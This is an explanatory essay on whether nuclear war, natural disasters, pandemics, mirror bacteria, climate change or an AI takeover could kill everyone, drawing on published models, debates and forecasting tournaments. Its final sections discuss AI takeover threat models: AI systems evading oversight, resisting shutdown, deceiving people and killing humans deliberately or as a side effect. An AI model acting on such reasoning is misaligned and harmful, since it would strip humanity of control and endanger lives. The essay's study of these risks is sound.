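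In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have after six nuclear wars of different sizes. The table shows four of these wars, with the soot from each in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The first three are between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia.

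| Soot | Weapons used | People killed directly | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the air over farmland cools by almost 15°C at its worst, and the cold lasts more than a decade. During the last ice age, the global average temperature was only about 5°C lower than it is now. Crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years. Of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the study's countries in 2010, between 1 and 1.4 billion would still have food, depending on how many of those killed directly would otherwise have starved.

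These figures depend heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat all their stored food in the first year, and that each country feeds as many of its own people as it can. They did not allow for farmers switching to hardier crops or for emergency foods that need little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that such foods could provide adequate diets if people prepared in advance. If countries shared all their food, and people wasted none and ate the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even in the 47 Tg war. But the study also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, and radioactive contamination of farmland, all of which would make the famine worse.

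Even with its pessimistic assumptions about trade, the model shows no direct route to extinction. About a billion people would still have food, and 99.99 per cent of them would have to die to leave about 100,000 survivors.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that it probably wouldn't cool the planet much, because too little soot would rise high enough. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected that the team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn, in strong winds and dry air, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. The team later modelled a fire with much more fuel and got a firestorm, but still found little soot in the stratosphere.

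The dry air may be the most serious problem with the Los Alamos result. When water vapour condenses in a column of smoke, it releases heat that pushes the smoke higher. When researchers compared dry and moist air, they found that smoke rose much higher in moist air, and that a relative humidity of about 50 per cent was enough for it to reach the stratosphere. Most of the world is at least that humid for most of the year. This weakens the result, though it doesn't show how many cities would burn intensely enough for this to happen.

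At the request of Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed the whole chain from explosions to famine. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), finds the greatest uncertainty at the two ends, in how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Modern buildings may not burn like those of the 1940s, and nobody knows how rubble would burn or how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rose. The committee ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. For future studies it proposed a large war of 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia and colleagues' largest war. It also thought countries were more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. The 150 Tg war is therefore best treated as a worst case. One estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 30 Tg, with a 90 per cent range of 14 to 66, which would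 put it among the India–Pakistan wars in the table.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because nuclear weapons are less useful to a country that would starve after its own successful attack. He adds that neither side has been politically neutral. Both sides agree that the planet would cool substantially if enough soot rose high enough. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

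Even with newer models, it is still unclear how the climate would respond to smaller amounts of soot. Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, simulated wars that produced 12 to 24 Tg of soot. Like earlier studies, they found years of global cooling, but they also found a brief warming of the land in the first northern summer. Robock, who reviewed the paper, asked why the soot disappeared so much faster than in earlier models. A second reviewer noted that three of the four scenarios rested on only three simulations each. Cheung replied to both reviews in April 2026. A warm first summer could save part of a harvest, but the warming has not been explained and may be an artifact of one model.

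The dispute over soot greatly affects estimates of how many people would die, but has much less bearing on whether anyone would survive. Even the largest war Xia modelled leaves about a billion people with food, and the sceptics expect less soot than that. Extinction would be likely only if the models badly underestimated the effects. The world's nuclear arsenals have also shrunk, from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023.

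### Could islands still feed themselves?

The sea holds a lot of heat, so islands would cool less than continents, and the Southern Hemisphere would get slightly less smoke. The researchers Boyd and Wilson looked for island countries that could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. They reduced each country's 2013 food production by the losses that Xia's team had modelled. Five of the 38 island countries stayed above the threshold in the 150 Tg war.

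| Country | Kilocalories per person per day in 2013 | After a 150 Tg war | Additional people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

Boyd and Wilson revised some of these figures before publishing the work in a journal, but kept their conclusions. Australia and New Zealand together have about 30 million people. If 99 per cent of them died, the 300,000 left would still be a large population by the standards of the earlier estimates, and they would live in two countries instead of scattered around the world.

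The calculation assumes that farms keep working, which might be harder than growing crops in the cold. New Zealand depends on trade for fuel, machinery and spare parts, and without them people might be unable to harvest, refrigerate or transport food. Boyd and Wilson think the country could fall back to eighteenth-century farming, and they reject Ord's view that it would probably keep most of its technology and institutions. They conclude that a nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction directly but might cause an existential catastrophe, because the places most likely to survive might not be able to restart an industrial world.

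The food figures are also averages and would not hold everywhere within a country. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites estimates that New Zealand's crop yields would fall by 8 to 61 per cent. If temperatures fell by 3°C, wheat in the Canterbury region would ripen about 40 days late, and grain further south might not ripen at all. Australia and New Zealand would also probably receive many refugees from hungry countries, who could use up the food surplus or bring skills that the islands lacked.

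*No Place to Hide?* singles out large islands as resilient because small ones rarely have the industry to make their own fuel and medicine and are more vulnerable to tsunamis and rising seas.

### Could an asteroid or a volcano kill everyone?

A large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption would also kill most of its victims by blocking sunlight, with dust or sulphur instead of soot. The asteroid that probably ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across, and more than three quarters of species died out. Ord thinks a similar impact would threaten humanity with extinction, while other researchers expect some people to survive. Unlike the dinosaurs, people have stored food and heated shelter. Whether anyone survived would depend more on how long the impact stopped farming than on how many people it killed on the first day, and nobody has shown how long that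 would be.

Such impacts are extremely rare. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and put the chance that one of that size hits Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. Most of these are much smaller than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. An asteroid one kilometre across has about a thousandth of the volume of one ten kilometres across, and its impact would be much easier to survive. But civilisation may be more fragile than the species. Baum suggests treating any asteroid over 100 metres across as a possible global catastrophe, because nobody knows how large an impact would make civilisation collapse.

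Volcanoes are a more frequent danger. Boyd and Wilson estimate that eruptions large enough to cause serious concern happen roughly once every 680 to 2,100 years. Estimates for eruptions as large as Toba, in Indonesia, range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million. Toba erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have been the worst volcanic disaster our species has lived through. Scientists once thought it nearly wiped out humanity, leaving only 1,000 breeding pairs, but more recent evidence makes this unlikely. Plant remains in the mud of Lake Malawi show little lasting change in East Africa's vegetation at the time. The near-extinction account is therefore weak evidence for how close to extinction an eruption can bring us, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone.

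The people who lived through Toba were foragers, though, and almost everyone now depends on farms, so a cold decade would probably kill a much larger share of today's population than of theirs. It would also leave many more people alive, because there are so many more of us and some would have food stores and the means to fish at sea. After Tambora erupted in 1815, farmers in New England sold livestock they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had considered unpalatable. Wilson, Valler and colleagues chose Tambora because it is the largest eruption in the historical record, and studied its effects on 31 large populated islands in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*. Their results suggest that southern islands may suffer less from a volcanic winter, as they do in the models of nuclear winter.

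Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that last hundreds of thousands of years, are the volcanic events most likely to outlast any store of food. They seem to have contributed to three of the five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years. But they occur only once every 20 to 30 million years, and a slow start could give people time to adapt. Exploding stars could also strip away much of the ozone layer, perhaps once every 250 to 500 million years.

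### Why does disease rarely wipe out a species?

Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. A disease that spreads by contact has fewer people to infect as its victims die and others avoid each other. People also differ in their immunity, so some recover from infections that kill almost everyone else. Epidemics killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, by one estimate, but several million people survived.

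Let *u* be the share of people who never catch a disease and *s* the share of infected people who live. In a world of 8 billion, the number of survivors is

8 billion × [*u* + (1 − *u*)*s*].

| People who never catch it (*u*) | Infected people who live (*s*) | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 159 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 16 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
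| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 16,000 |

To bring humanity near its minimum viable population, a disease would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. If it did only one of these, millions of people would survive. This calculation leaves out deaths from the hunger and violence that might follow, but no researcher seems to have published a plausible account of how a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself. A pandemic could still contribute to extinction if it struck people already weakened by another catastrophe.

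Some of the people isolated enough to escape a pandemic would struggle to continue the species. Submarine crews and the staff of most Antarctic stations are small groups without children, and they would have to come home when their supplies ran out. Isolated peoples in the Amazon and elsewhere already live without industry, but many of their communities are very small. Islands that closed their borders could protect far more people. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population.

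Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, ranked 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people, by how well they could serve as refuges. They later noted, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, that islands had done relatively well during Covid-19. This is encouraging, but the islands kept importing goods throughout, and Covid-19 was far less deadly than the pandemics that would make a refuge necessary. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) warns that birds can carry some diseases across the sea, which a ban on ships and aircraft would not prevent.

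Hopes of surviving different catastrophes also depend partly on the same few places. Boyd and Wilson recommend preparing Australia and New Zealand as refuges from pandemics, and those countries also do best in models of nuclear winter. If a war drove refugees there during a pandemic, the two countries could lose their food surplus and their isolation at once.

### Would a deliberate pandemic be different?

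The reassuring history of natural disease is a poor guide to the worst that people could do. Natural selection favors germs that spread and has no tendency to produce ones that leave no survivors, but a person might aim to kill everyone. Advances in biology could one day allow people to create agents more dangerous than any in nature.

Very few groups have wanted to cause so much harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with nearly apocalyptic beliefs, killed people in nerve gas attacks in the 1990s but came nowhere near causing a global catastrophe. Governments have far greater resources, and some ran large biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. A treaty now bans such weapons, though a country could break it secretly. But governments usually want to win a war and survive it, so they have a strong reason not to release something that would kill their own people.

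A deliberate pandemic would face some of the same obstacles as a natural one. It would have to reach isolated people, and survivors would avoid contact and look for treatments. How well this worked would depend on how early they noticed the danger, since closing a border helps only if the disease has not already crossed it. These obstacles make extinction hard to cause on purpose, but they are less reassuring than the natural record.

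### What if a germ did not need human contact?

In December 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each one.

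They worried because living things recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to feed on it. The biologists thought it could spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species, a danger "of unprecedented scope and scale".

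If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, much of the reassurance about pandemics would not apply. The bacteria could live in soil and water and spread without contact between people, so closing an island's borders might not keep them out. They would not die out when their human victims did, so they could outlast any supply of food. Drugs might protect individual people, but nobody could treat every crop and wild plant, so survivors might lose the means to feed themselves. On this account, mirror bacteria come closer to being unsurvivable than any other hazard discussed here.

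All of this is prediction, because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. It might struggle to find food it could use, since most nutrients made by living things have the ordinary form, and some immune defences might still work against it. It might do terrible damage in some environments and very little in others. People can avoid the danger without settling these questions, because a mirror bacterium, unlike an asteroid or a volcano, could exist only if someone chose to make one.

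### Could climate change kill everyone?

Heat could kill everyone directly only if it made every region uninhabitable, including mountains and land near the poles. Warming could last for many centuries, far longer than any store of food would, but unlike a nuclear winter it takes decades to build up, which gives people time to move and change what they grow. The National Academies similarly warn that nobody can predict the effects of sudden cooling simply by reversing studies of gradual warming.

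How extreme warming could become is still uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expects a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, but does not rule out more. In one simple model, some low clouds that reflect sunlight break up at about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, which adds another 8°C. This result is very uncertain. Warming of 6°C would bring temperatures that Earth last had about 50 million years ago. Mammals lived through that period, so such heat would not have to make the whole planet uninhabitable. But their survival does not show that people could grow enough food, because we depend on crops such as wheat and rice.

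Kemp (2023) argues in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that researchers have neglected the worst cases. More than 60 per cent of the IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than 10 per cent of the temperatures mentioned in the panel's reports are that high. Writers disagree about whether warming could cause extinction. Mark Lynas thinks 5 to 6°C or more could lead to it, while David Wallace-Wells expects humanity to survive any warming we can foresee. MacAskill finds it hard to see how climate change could directly cause even a collapse.

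Kemp finds MacAskill's and Ord's assessments the least convincing of these, partly because Ord's definition of existential risk depends on what people value. But that objection is not a reason to expect extinction. Kemp also acknowledges that the papers calling climate change an "existential threat" never explain how warming would lead to mass death. His strongest point is that nobody has done a thorough assessment, so confidence either way is premature.

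Kemp worries more that warming could make other disasters more likely or harder to survive. Droughts contributed to the fall of many past states, though the outcome often depended on the society. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with little sign of trouble, but broke down during a similar one when it was unequal and at war. Modern research links warming to conflict in countries with weak governments or ethnic divisions, though nobody knows whether the link would be stronger in a much hotter world.

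Indirect effects like these could matter even if heat alone could never kill everyone. Suppose warming raised the chance of a large nuclear war this century from 10 to 15 per cent, and one such war in a hundred led to extinction. Warming would then add 1 in 2,000 to the risk of extinction. Anyone adding up the risks should count this increase only once, since it could be listed under either climate change or nuclear war.

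Efforts to control warming could create another link between disasters. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. This might make the world safer in ordinary times, but the spraying would have to continue for as long as greenhouse gas levels stayed high. If a war or pandemic stopped it, warming that would otherwise have taken decades could arrive within years, and the survivors would have to cope with both disasters at once.

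The table compares the hazards by the strongest reasons for and against expecting survivors.

| Hazard | Strongest reason to expect survivors | Strongest reason to doubt it | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even the worst famine in Xia's models leaves about a billion people with food | The cold could last a decade, and farms might fail without imported fuel and parts | Detailed models, but a serious dispute over soot and little knowledge of how societies would respond |
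| Asteroid 10 km across | People are widespread and have stored food | The last one wiped out more than three quarters of species | Good on how often impacts happen, poor on whether people could outlast one |
| Supervolcano | Humans survived Toba, apparently without coming close to extinction | Almost everyone now depends on farming | Good on past eruptions, but estimates of how often the largest occur differ by a factor of 100 |
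| Natural pandemic | Some people avoid infection and others recover | It could strike people already weakened by another catastrophe | Fairly strong, with a long record in humans and other species |
| Deliberate pandemic | It would still have to reach isolated people | Natural diseases are a poor guide to what someone might create | Weak, with no close precedent |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody has to make one, and one might not thrive in nature | Neither isolation nor medicine might protect people and their food | Theoretical, with no such organism to study |
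| Climate change | Some regions should stay habitable, and people would have decades to adapt | Extreme warming could make other catastrophes more likely and harder to survive | Strong on moderate warming, weak on extreme warming and its effects on society |

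## Would an AI that took control leave survivors?

People who survived an asteroid impact or a nuclear winter would have to cope with cold and hunger, but nothing would be working to stop them from recovering. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might look for survivors, respond to their defenses, and keep them from rebuilding. Living in many separate groups would protect people much less against an AI that searched for each group in turn.

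Most writing on this question starts from an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seize effectively all power. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not make humanity lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Any estimate of how many people would survive a takeover is therefore about systems that do not yet exist, although Axios also reports that some AI agents have already acted autonomously and maliciously.

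### Killing on purpose and killing as a side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody would survive an AI takeover. Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that they expect people who build superhuman AI to lose control of it by default. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes the outcome they consider most likely, in which the AI consumes the Earth for resources while pursuing some other goal. They don't claim to be certain, and they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

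Soares had explained the reasoning in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumed a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that was completely indifferent to us. Living things contain energy that it could use, and the Sun gives off far more. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI never touched anything alive. Being able to mine asteroids would not make it spare us, because it could use both the asteroids and the Earth.

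Soares gave a separate reason why an AI might kill people deliberately. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thought killing everyone would be easier for the AI than monitoring them well enough to prevent this.

An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to find every community, including those on remote islands. If it instead froze the Earth as a side effect of its activities, people would die wherever they hid, and an ordinary refuge would not save them unless the AI chose to maintain it.

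### What would it cost to spare people?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He thought that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by roughly a month. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies within the AI's reach would move out of range during that time. Christiano estimated the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. For humanity today, a trillionth would be about 100 dollars a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. He argued that even a tiny preference about whether we live or die would matter more to the AI than such a small loss.

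Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in autumn 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expected that sparing people would probably delay the AI by less than a month and use well below a billionth of its resources. Keeping digital copies of people's minds would take the least, and moving people into shelters while the AI's industry ruined the planet would take more. Preserving the Earth itself would take the most, but probably still less than a billionth.

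An AI that took control would not necessarily leave survivors just because doing so would use few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky notes that the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares this to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is $77.18. Arnault would not give someone that amount merely because he can afford to.

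An AI that slightly valued human survival might still not give up the resources needed for it. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples. Similarly, an AI that liked having people around but preferred what it could do with one more galaxy would take the galaxy.

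Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a small share of whatever it had, however large that share was in absolute terms. He thinks people often care this way, since even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter agreed that people do, but thought this described AI systems that learn by maximising a reward poorly. The two could therefore agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing us, and even on whether it would prefer us alive, but still disagree about whether it would spare us.

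### Would it care, or have a reason to trade?

Greenblatt thinks an AI might care a little about people because of preferences it picked up in training. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that most slightly human-like preferences would not lead to a slightly nice future for humanity. An AI that acts kindly 95 per cent of the time may not be 95 per cent kind, because it could have many other reasons for acting that way. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of us instead of keeping us.

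He did not expect ordinary trade to save us either, because an AI that could rearrange matter freely could turn the atoms in our bodies into a better trading partner. Cars made most horses unnecessary, and the horses that remain are alive largely because people like them.

The AI might instead keep humans alive to trade with someone who wanted us alive, such as aliens it expected to meet. Greenblatt and Christiano also take seriously a more speculative idea called acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other would respond. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store our brain states and sell them to aliens, but he has little faith in the more exotic arguments. Other critics note that a buyer might prefer frozen or digital humans to living ones, so a successful trade might not feel much like survival to the people being traded.

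Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, defended Christiano's position, arguing that an AI would not need to kill people to stop them from building a rival. It could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, he said, and they would use little energy compared with the person's body. If he is right, Soares's argument that an AI would kill people deliberately applies mainly to an AI not yet powerful enough to guard everyone.

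Christiano also thought the greatest danger would come before any AI was fully secure. A weak AI might kill many people because it could not otherwise be sure of defeating them. If several AIs were at war, each might use up the Earth to avoid falling behind. An AI that waited a few days could lose a large share of the total to its rivals, even if the AIs as a group lost almost nothing. He considered both scenarios more likely to kill us than a single AI acting out of pure indifference.

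Human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population, which Greenblatt takes as some evidence that an AI takeover might do the same. But his critics point out that people who seize a country usually want subjects to rule and trading partners abroad, and an AI with enough robots might not need either.

### How likely is it that everyone would die?

Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. He considered three causes of death.

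| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that everyone dies | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| The AI wants to kill people, or alter them in a way as bad as death | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The struggle for power | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
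| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The average of 50 per cent combines very different outcomes. In a quarter of cases everyone dies, and in the rest about 35 per cent do, which would leave over 5 billion people alive. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they agree to become digital copies, so some of his survivors might have no biological body.

The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on motives. Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would be too weak at 15 to 20 per cent. It might be too weak if the AI was very impatient, was racing against others, or never got round to such a minor goal. Together, these figures give about a 70 per cent chance that slight motives would protect people. But one reader who accepted the general reasoning put the chance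 of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would lower the result to roughly 10 per cent.

Greenblatt has revised his estimates both up and down. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if so, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance of near-extinction. He later lowered the chance of more than 99 per cent dying to 20 per cent. After publishing his 2025 notes he became more pessimistic again, and in the comments he gave a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill most people and a 25 per cent chance of something like extinction. If the second figure also covers industrial expansion alone, adding the other two causes brings the total to about one in three. He calls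 the notes low-effort, and none of these figures is based on data.

These estimates all assume that a takeover has happened, so they can't be compared directly with general forecasts of extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If AI can cause extinction only through a takeover, and a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, a 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI implies a 40 per cent chance of a takeover. If every takeover kills everyone, the same risk implies only a 10 per cent chance of a takeover.

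### What did RAND find?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They did not count a catastrophe that left a few thousand people alive as extinction, since Vermeer thinks such a population could eventually revive the species.

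Researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war with the weapons that exist today. But at a RAND panel that The Debrief covered in *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, a researcher named Geist said that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of killing everyone if it really wanted to.

The RAND team was less reassuring about pathogens. The main obstacle for an AI would be communities that isolated themselves, and the team could not determine whether an AI would overcome that obstacle. They wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

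The clearest challenge to the hypothesis was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate effort to make the planet too hot to live on. The team thought ordinary climate change would not be enough, but gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could be. The report calls this a true extinction threat, though The Sociable also quotes it as saying it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing it.

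The team concluded that in all three cases an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

The study does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because it did not examine the outcome they consider most likely. RAND looked at known hazards and found that none would plausibly cause extinction unless someone intended it. An AI that covered the Earth in factories or blocked the Sun could cause extinction without intending to. But it would first need enormous industrial power, and RAND's list of obstacles gives some idea of how hard that might be to get while people could still resist. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human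 Extinction* is a critical response on the forum LessWrong, where one reader complained that it needed a concrete example.

### Could everyone live and still lose the future?

With most hazards, the number of survivors affects the chance of recovery, *p*. After an AI takeover, *p* could be close to zero even if billions of people survived, because the AI would control what they could do. On the total view, most of the loss would then come when the AI took power, and killing the survivors would add comparatively little. This is one reason Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction.

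How much of the future would be lost depends on what we compare it with. An AI that spared everyone might leave them the Earth for as long as it stayed habitable, which could allow something like Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. A bloodless takeover need not reduce that number, but it would eliminate practically all of the 10⁵² lives he estimates for the reachable universe. Shulman objected to treating the larger figure as the only comparison that matters, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

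Loss of control is a separate harm from loss of life, and a count of lives can miss it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: biological extinction (the end of *Homo sapiens*), irreversible civilisational collapse, and permanent disempowerment. In the third, humanity would have lost meaningful influence over its long-term direction and any realistic way to regain it, though it might remain numerous and prosperous.

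Disempowerment could happen gradually, without a takeover or any sudden disaster. People might hand over one decision after another because automated systems seemed more reliable, and each choice might be reasonable. But over time they could lose the institutions and skills needed to challenge or replace those systems. Governments might keep their formal authority without being able to use it.

The paper's formula for existential risk therefore has a separate term for existential outcomes without a catastrophe. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and an 80 per cent chance that humanity then avoids all three endpoints, the catastrophe contributes a risk of 2 per cent. A further 3 per cent chance of losing control gradually would bring the total to 5 per cent, so a study of catastrophes alone would leave out more than half of the risk.

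The following table applies the three endpoints to some possible futures, assuming that each arrangement is permanent.

| Future | Biological extinction? | Civilisation lost? | Agency lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI leaves a few thousand foragers and stops them from rebuilding | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI keeps billions of people comfortable but decides everything | No | No | Yes |
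| Everyone chooses to become a digital copy, and the copies govern themselves | Yes | Depends on whether the copies count as human | Depends on whether the copies count as human |
| One person rules the world through an obedient AI | No | No | Unclear |

The division clearly separates the first three futures, which a single category of existential catastrophe would lump together. It also shows that each outcome needs its own evidence. An AI that could wreck the world's institutions might still be unable to reach every survivor, and people who depend on AI might still be able to take back control.

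Loss of agency and extinction overlap, so adding their probabilities counts some outcomes twice. If every takeover is permanent and a quarter of them kill everyone, the chance of losing agency after a takeover is 100 per cent and the chance of extinction is 25 per cent, which would add up to 125 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves warn about this overlap. It would be clearer to report that 25 per cent of takeovers end in extinction and 75 per cent leave survivors without control.

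The fourth future is awkward to classify because the paper defines extinction by species. The paper acknowledges that successors might carry on humanity's prospects, and that anyone who allows for this would have to revise the classification. Greenblatt would not call this future extinction.

The last future shows that "agency" is the least precise of the three terms. The paper represents it by a number between 0 and 1, but gives no way to measure it and doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A dictator's subjects would have no more say than an AI's subjects, yet a human would still be in charge. Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia covers both cases, because it depends on whether the future is worth having rather than on who controls it.

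At the RAND panel, a researcher named Boudreaux described an existential loss in which people stay alive but no longer do anything meaningful or feel connected to one another, according to The Debrief. People could vote for such a life and keep control, including the power to change their minds, without reaching any of the three endpoints.

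## How likely is a catastrophe to kill everyone rather than most people?

Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone is a conditional probability, and the same question applies to any hazard. If a global catastrophe happens, how likely is it that nobody survives? Almost any extinction would also count as a global catastrophe, so the answer is roughly

P(extinction) / P(catastrophe).

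People rarely forecast this ratio directly, but we can calculate it when the same group has forecast both probabilities.

### What did forecasters predict in 2022?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other.

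The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10 per cent of people within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. In a world of 8 billion, a catastrophe could leave nearly 7.2 billion people alive, but extinction would require 99.99994 per cent to die. Strictly speaking, an event with a few thousand survivors would be a near-extinction, though Rodriguez suspects that even 8,000 scattered people would probably die out.

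The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe suggests that a catastrophe would have about a 30 per cent chance of ending in extinction on the experts' figures, and 11 per cent on the superforecasters'.

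The ratios vary much more between hazards. The AI figures below, and those for natural hazards other than disease, come from a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The nuclear figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the disease figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts in each row specialize in that hazard.

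| Hazard | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
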